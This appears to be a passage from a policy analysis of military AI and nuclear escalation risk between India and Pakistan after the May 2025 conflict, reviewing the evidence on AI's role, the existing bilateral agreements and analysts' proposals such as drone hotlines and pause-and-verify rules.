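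McClafferty considers the strike the most serious risk of inadvertent escalation in the conflict. She argues that Pakistan could have seen it as a demonstration that India was able to destroy the Pakistani nuclear command and so prevent retaliation. Former Indian officers told her that India had not meant to attack nuclear facilities. One added that hitting a target so close to a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. India therefore seems to have applied the pressure deliberately, but it could not control how Pakistan would interpret it.

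There are only hints of how Pakistan interpreted the strike. Indian media reported intercepted communications in which Pakistanis worried about further attacks on their command systems. Pakistan's announcement of a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees decisions on nuclear use, is stronger evidence because it was public, but the defence minister denied it within three hours. The announcement may have been meant for Washington as much as for Delhi. The strike also can't explain why American officials first became alarmed, since Vance had called Modi more than five hours before it.

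The 2025 strike on Nur Khan supports the argument that conventional attacks can come dangerously close to nuclear command and control, but not the argument that AI makes such attacks more likely. Nur Khan is a large, fixed air base that India had already bombed in 1971, so India did not need AI to find it.

The 2025 conflict offers some evidence against the fear that India could disarm Pakistan in a first strike. Lalwani and colleagues report that India failed to track Pakistan's aircraft continuously. This suggests it was nowhere near able to find almost every mobile missile launcher, as such a strike would require. But they also note that some former Indian officers see value in exposing Pakistan's inability to protect its arsenal, and Pakistani planners may take such talk more seriously than India's performance.

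### Disinformation, AI-made and otherwise

In the SIPRI paper *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) makes the boldest claim about AI in the conflict. He writes that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled" into an extended conflict, with a direct nuclear confrontation possible. He cites two press articles as evidence. In one, mainstream broadcasters in both countries are reported to have carried false stories of victories and captured territory based on artificially generated content. In the other, India's most senior officer says the armed forces spent 15 per cent of their time countering fake news.

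AI-made material did circulate. McClafferty mentions fabricated video and audio of Indian officials apologising to Pakistan and of Pakistani leaders conceding defeat. In *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, a study for Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026) find that disinformation on social media increased steadily during the conflict, and they describe a growing role for AI in it. They also blame recommendation systems designed to hold users' attention for amplifying unreliable posts, whether or not the posts were made with AI.

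The rumour most directly about nuclear weapons did not require generative AI. Social media users claimed that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, and that radiation was leaking. Clary found minimal evidence for the strike, which the Indian Air Force denied, and fact-checkers traced one of the videos shared with the claim to 2015. Pakistan's leaders were well placed to know whether anyone had bombed their storage site, so the rumour was more likely to mislead the public and foreign governments than the people who could order a nuclear response.

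None of this evidence shows that a falsehood, AI-made or recycled, reached a leader and changed a decision. The 15 per cent figure, if accurate, shows that false stories took up the Indian military's time. It also suggests that officers recognised many of them as false. Wan's fear that better fakes might succeed in a future crisis is reasonable, but the events of this one don't support the word "easily".

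Official statements probably did more damage. For two days Pakistan's military falsely denied having sent drones into India, so the Indian counterattack of 8 May looked to the Pakistani public like fresh aggression. Pakistan's spokesman said India had "lost the plot". The denial increased the pressure to escalate, and some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government should already have hit back.

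### What AI demonstrably did

The best evidence of military AI in the fighting is an Indian officer's acknowledgement that India used an AI targeting system. This does not show which strikes depended on the system, or whether India would have chosen different targets without it.

Clary never mentions AI in his detailed account of the four days. He attributes the damage in Pakistan mainly to cruise missiles, rockets and drones, and much of the loss of life to small arms, mortars and artillery. The Harpy and Harop come closest to autonomous weapons because they can home in on a radar's emissions, but that is an old form of automation. India's Akashteer system, which connects air-defence sensors and weapons, is also automated, and Lalwani and colleagues treat it as a model for later projects. Outside observers have credited Pakistan's shooting down of Indian aircraft to closer links between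 radars and fighters, and Indian officials say China supplied live intelligence, but neither explanation establishes that Pakistan used AI.

### Restraint, and the lessons both sides drew

Clary's overall judgement is fairly reassuring. Each side sometimes surprised the other, but both calibrated their attacks, and neither accidentally escalated by several steps at once. Crewed aircraft apparently stayed on their own side of the border, and ground forces did not exchange fire south of Kashmir. McClafferty stresses that India avoided mobilising its army in a way that threatened an invasion, which would have approached the first of Kidwai's red lines, the loss of a large part of Pakistan's territory. SIPRI likewise found in its 2026 yearbook that the two governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

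Overt nuclear signalling was also lower than in many earlier crises between the two countries, but this is only limited reassurance. Clary thinks it possible that American intelligence detected a change in Pakistan's stockpile on 8 or 9 May. If so, some of the signalling took place out of public view.

Threlkeld directs the Stimson Center's South Asia program and revisited the conflict with Clary in the center's *Reflections on the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026). She is more worried about what the two militaries learned from fighting without nuclear escalation. In *Foreign Affairs*, she argues that both now expect the next war to depend on striking faster, farther and in greater volume, and are buying weapons and reorganising their forces accordingly. Both also seem increasingly sure that heavier conventional fighting would not lead to nuclear use. Modi has said India will "not tolerate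 any nuclear blackmail", and Pakistan's military has threatened to hit the farthest parts of India.

McClafferty's interviews suggest the same thing. India believes it proved that there is room for conventional war below the nuclear threshold, while Pakistan believes it denied India that room. Each can therefore enter the next crisis expecting the other to back down. One interviewee told her that the next crisis "will not start from zero" but from where the two sides stopped on 10 May.

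Threlkeld accepts that a war of precision strikes makes deliberate nuclear use less likely than a ground invasion would. She worries more about inadvertent use, as unfamiliar weapons reach more sensitive targets. Four days of fighting that stayed conventional can't confirm that forecast. India has since sped up a $3.2 billion programme for 52 military satellites, and it wants AI to combine what its sensors collect. These investments would help with slow decisions and poor tracking of Pakistani forces, two weaknesses that Lalwani and colleagues identified and that limited what India could do in 2025.

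## What outside analysts recommend

India and Pakistan already have several confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. The main ones date from 2007 or earlier and do not mention AI. Much of what outside analysts now propose would extend or imitate them.

### The agreements already in place

The two armies' directors general of military operations have a hotline. In 2005 the governments decided to upgrade that line and set up another between their foreign secretaries, as Rediff reported.

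India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) forbids any action aimed at damaging the other country's reactors, enrichment plants or other sites that hold nuclear material. Each country must give the other the coordinates of its sites every 1 January. They did so in 2026 for the 35th year in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* reports that the agreement held through the May 2025 conflict.

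The non-attack agreement held partly because it leaves out the most sensitive targets. The text does not name command centres, so it gave no clear protection to the Strategic Plans Division's offices near Nur Khan. In the Carnegie paper *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility "Non-Attack" Agreement*, Dalton (2017) notes that it doesn't explicitly cover warhead storage sites either. He thinks both countries' lists of nuclear facilities are almost certainly incomplete, and the agreement has no provision for checking them.

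*Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, a 2005 agreement published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires India and Pakistan to give at least three days' notice before the five-day period in which either plans a test, and to keep the planned flight path at least 40 kilometres from the border. The agreement covers only surface-to-surface ballistic missiles. Arms Control Today, an American magazine, pointed out at the time that it left out cruise missiles, which Pakistan had first tested that August. A Pakistani embassy official told the magazine that both sides had reservations and hoped to move gradually towards wider commitments. Two decades later, the agreement still does not require India to announce tests of the BrahMos cruise missile.

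A 2007 agreement, *Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, also published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires India and Pakistan to notify each other immediately of any nuclear weapons accident that could spread fallout across the border or start a nuclear war. India could argue that this requirement never applied to a conventionally armed BrahMos missile. The agreement lapses every five years unless both sides renew it. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs last announced a renewal in 2017, which ran to 2022. If counted from the signing date, that term ended about two weeks before the accidental BrahMos launch, and the agreement's status since then is unclear.

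The 1991 *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations*, which PA-X reproduces, contains the rules closest to the drone problem, though it does not mention drones. Combat aircraft, including reconnaissance aircraft, must normally stay at least ten kilometres from the other side's airspace. If one strays across, its air force must investigate promptly and report the result. For urgent matters, the two sides can use the telephone line between their army headquarters.

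| Arrangement | Status | Cruise missiles | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military hotline | Officers agreed the 2025 ceasefire by telephone | Can discuss any incident | Can discuss any incident |
| Non-attack agreement, 1988 | Lists exchanged in January 2026 | Covered if aimed at a protected site | Covered if aimed at a protected site |
| Airspace agreement, 1991 | No expiry date in the text | Not covered | Not named |
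| Notice of missile tests, 2005 | Five-year terms, renewed automatically | Not covered | Not covered |
| Nuclear accidents, 2007 | Unclear since 2022 | Only in a nuclear weapons accident | Only in a nuclear weapons accident |

### Khan's four proposals

Khan argues that India and Pakistan can reduce the risks from military AI without a broad arms control treaty. Her simplest proposal is for both governments to declare that they will always keep nuclear launch under human control. This would reduce the fear of an automated launch and require little of either government, since neither has shown any wish to automate that decision. India has already come close to making this declaration. Ballawar (2026) reports in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* that India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "the decision to use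 nuclear weapons would be taken by humans".

But neither side could verify such a promise, and governments mean different things by "human control". *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, SIPRI, 2025) cites experts who call such pledges "little more than an illusion of safety" without standards to back them up. A declaration would also not cover AI in conventional forces, which Khan herself considers the real risk.

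She also wants a dedicated channel for drone incidents, with agreed procedures for identifying who launched a drone and for de-escalating. She argues that ordinary hotlines depend on people having time to establish what happened, which they might not have in a future incident involving a swarm, false radar tracks and software that gives wrong answers with high confidence. Each military would need officers on duty day and night who could quickly find out what their own army, air force and intelligence services had in the air. This would be much harder than setting up the line itself. An officer might give a wrong answer because he hadn't been told about a secret mission, or because he had been ordered to lie. If a militant group launched the drone, India might not believe Pakistan's denial even if it were true.

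Her "pause-and-verify" rule is the only one of the four that either country could adopt alone. Under the rule, an automated air-defence system could not expand its set of targets during an ambiguous alert until a second source had confirmed the threat. This would guard against automation bias. Khan would also have the two countries agree to tell each other quickly which systems had fired and what they had misidentified.

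Commanders under missile attack might ignore the rule, and an enemy who knew about it could create ambiguous alerts on purpose. The second source also has to be independent, because comparing two screens that show the same merged data doesn't verify anything. Merging sensor data with AI, as India plans to do, could make the picture clearer but leave fewer separate sources to check it against.

Khan's last proposal is an informal understanding that military and intelligence agencies on both sides would not conduct cyber operations against infrastructure close to nuclear command and control, because leaders might react rashly to an intrusion there. But India would need to know which networks to avoid, and Pakistan would be reluctant to reveal which ones its nuclear forces depend on.

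Spying is another difficulty, because a victim often can't tell whether an intruder only copied data or also prepared to alter it. In 2019, malware got into the administrative network of India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant and reportedly stole information, according to the Stimson Center's *Building a Bilateral Framework for Cybersecurity in South Asia*. A similar discovery in a military network during a crisis could cause far more alarm. Wan mentions as a possible precedent for restraint the initial talks that Russia and the United States began in 2021 on whether to put nuclear command systems off limits to cyber operations.

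### A drone swarm under the proposed rules

Suppose that in a quiet week an Indian air-defence system near Amritsar shows 40 small objects approaching from Pakistan at 120 kilometres an hour. They are ten kilometres from the border and will cross it in five minutes. The software labels them armed drones and proposes a suspected launch site inside Pakistan as a target.

Khan's rule would still let the crew shoot down drones that crossed the border, but they could not add the launch site as a target until a separate sensor had confirmed the threat. A thermal camera detects only 25 objects, which suggests some of the radar tracks are false. Meanwhile, an Indian duty officer uses the drone channel to report the time, place and number of objects.

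The Pakistani officer might reply that jamming has cut the link to a group of surveillance drones. India could test this by seeing whether the drones turn back once the jamming stops. If he says they aren't Pakistan's, the two sides can compare radar records to see where they took off. If nobody answers, India has lost little by waiting, because it can still strike the launch site later.

The same swarm would be much harder to deal with on a night like 8 May 2025. Pakistan was then publicly denying that it had sent any drones, and its officers would probably have repeated the denial on a dedicated channel. India would also have to consider that the drones might be meant to expose its radars before a missile attack, and that it could lose those radars if it paused. The arrangements would work best in peacetime, when restraint is already easier, as Pakistan's response to the stray BrahMos showed.

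### Proposals from SIPRI and Carnegie

Wan puts more weight on preparation. He wants governments to map how a conflict could escalate across cyber, space and conventional operations, and to discuss which actions each would find especially threatening. For India and Pakistan, it might be most useful to discuss how each would interpret a strike near a nuclear headquarters. But he suggests starting the more detailed talks among like-minded states, which would leave India and Pakistan until later. Pakistan would also have to decide how much to reveal about thresholds it deliberately keeps vague.

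His proposal to update existing crisis agreements is easier to apply. In 2021, Norway and Russia revised their agreement on incidents at sea to include remotely operated deep-sea vehicles and cover a larger area. India and Pakistan could likewise add drones to the 1991 airspace agreement and cruise missiles to the 2005 agreement on missile tests. Neither change would require defining AI, so both are more practical than many of the newer ideas.

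Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for incidents involving AI and say these could be "particularly relevant" to India and Pakistan. They also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They say the ban might have to cover every dual-capable platform to stop states from evading it by calling a weapon conventional. In South Asia, that would include many of the aircraft and missiles that both countries rely on for conventional war. The wider ban would do more to limit the danger, but it would also give both militaries much stronger reasons to reject it.

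In their June 2025 SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer focus on the people who use decision-support systems. They recommend training these users to question a system's output and check it against other sources, and suggest requiring several people to approve critical steps before any nuclear use. India and Pakistan could each do this without negotiating. The extra approvals would probably add more protection if they also applied to conventional strikes across the border, because nuclear use already requires several steps in both countries.

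Dalton's 2017 proposals, which do not involve AI, would extend the non-attack agreement to large dams and have each country warn the other of terrorist threats to protected sites. India has 5,102 large dams and Pakistan 163, so he suggests that each list an equal number, perhaps its 50 or 75 most important. The warnings would address terrorism, a more common cause of crises than software errors. They would also require intelligence agencies to risk exposing their sources to an enemy, and India might dismiss a Pakistani warning as an attempt to avoid blame.

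### Where the two governments stand

Pakistan has been among the more vocal supporters of a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. India takes part in the talks but opposes categorical bans and prefers flexible, non-binding norms. Khan notes that neither country has supported autonomous decisions on nuclear use, and sees this as common ground.

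India and Pakistan both abstained on 1 December 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, report that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Pakistan objected that the text ignored risks from AI outside nuclear command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states manage those systems and what they disclose about them. Ballawar, who used to work with India's foreign ministry, thinks India abstained because the text didn't reflect the security concerns of all states, especially nuclear powers outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but this isn't an official explanation.

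On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations record lists neither India nor Pakistan among the states that opposed it or abstained. But it mainly arranged further discussions in Geneva, so it required little of either country.

Their positions also differed at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Pakistan endorsed the summit's Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text that supports human control over decisions on nuclear use, but India did not. Some interest in common rules remains in India. In September 2026 Sujan Chinoy, head of a leading Indian defence institute, spoke in favour of global norms at a forum in Beijing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026).

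The two governments are closest to agreement on nuclear launch, where AI is the least immediate concern. They are further apart on autonomous conventional weapons, which analysts expect to cause more problems. A joint statement on launch authority looks achievable, but it would be weak evidence that they could agree on harder issues.

### Are AI-specific measures worth pursuing?

One objection to all these ideas is that software doesn't start crises between India and Pakistan. In September 2019 the Stimson Center brought together more than 25 American, British, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani analysts to examine why these crises happen and how they grow. They discussed terrorist attacks, the dispute over Kashmir, each side's misreading of the other's resolve, and a less active American role. They also discussed new technology, partly because it gives leaders ways to strike that seem to carry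 little risk, but it was one factor among many.

In their simulation, participants disagreed about which act started a crisis, a problem no drone channel could solve. Indian participants counted a terrorist attack as the first move and India's military response as the second, while others counted India's response as the first. Governments that disagree about this will also disagree about which of them is entitled to strike last. In another scenario, India had seized a large area and badly damaged Pakistan's army. The group playing Pakistan's planners was confident that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons, while the group playing India's planners thought Pakistan would probably try to end the fighting.

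Poor communication between India and Pakistan is also a broader problem. The two countries last held a strategic dialogue in 2011, according to a May 2026 article in South Asian Voices. A new hotline would help little if officials were told not to answer it. *From Stockholm to Islamabad*, a 2025 essay from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, argues that tools for reducing nuclear risk already exist but that governments aren't using them urgently enough.

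Khan replies that her measures "do not require deep trust", only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. Recent history partly supports her. India and Pakistan exchanged their nuclear lists less than eight months after bombing each other, and their officers could still arrange a ceasefire by telephone. But the list exchange has lasted partly because it requires far less of the two countries than a cyber agreement that kept spies out of valuable networks would.

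Her reply is strongest for pause-and-verify rules and operator training, since each country could adopt them for its own protection without having to trust the other. They would be useful even if the sceptics are right about AI, because tired officers and faulty radars also cause false alarms. A drone channel needs some cooperation but could start as an addition to the 1991 agreement. None of these measures would stop the next terrorist attack or settle Kashmir, but they would take little diplomatic effort away from those problems, which the two governments are hardly discussing now.
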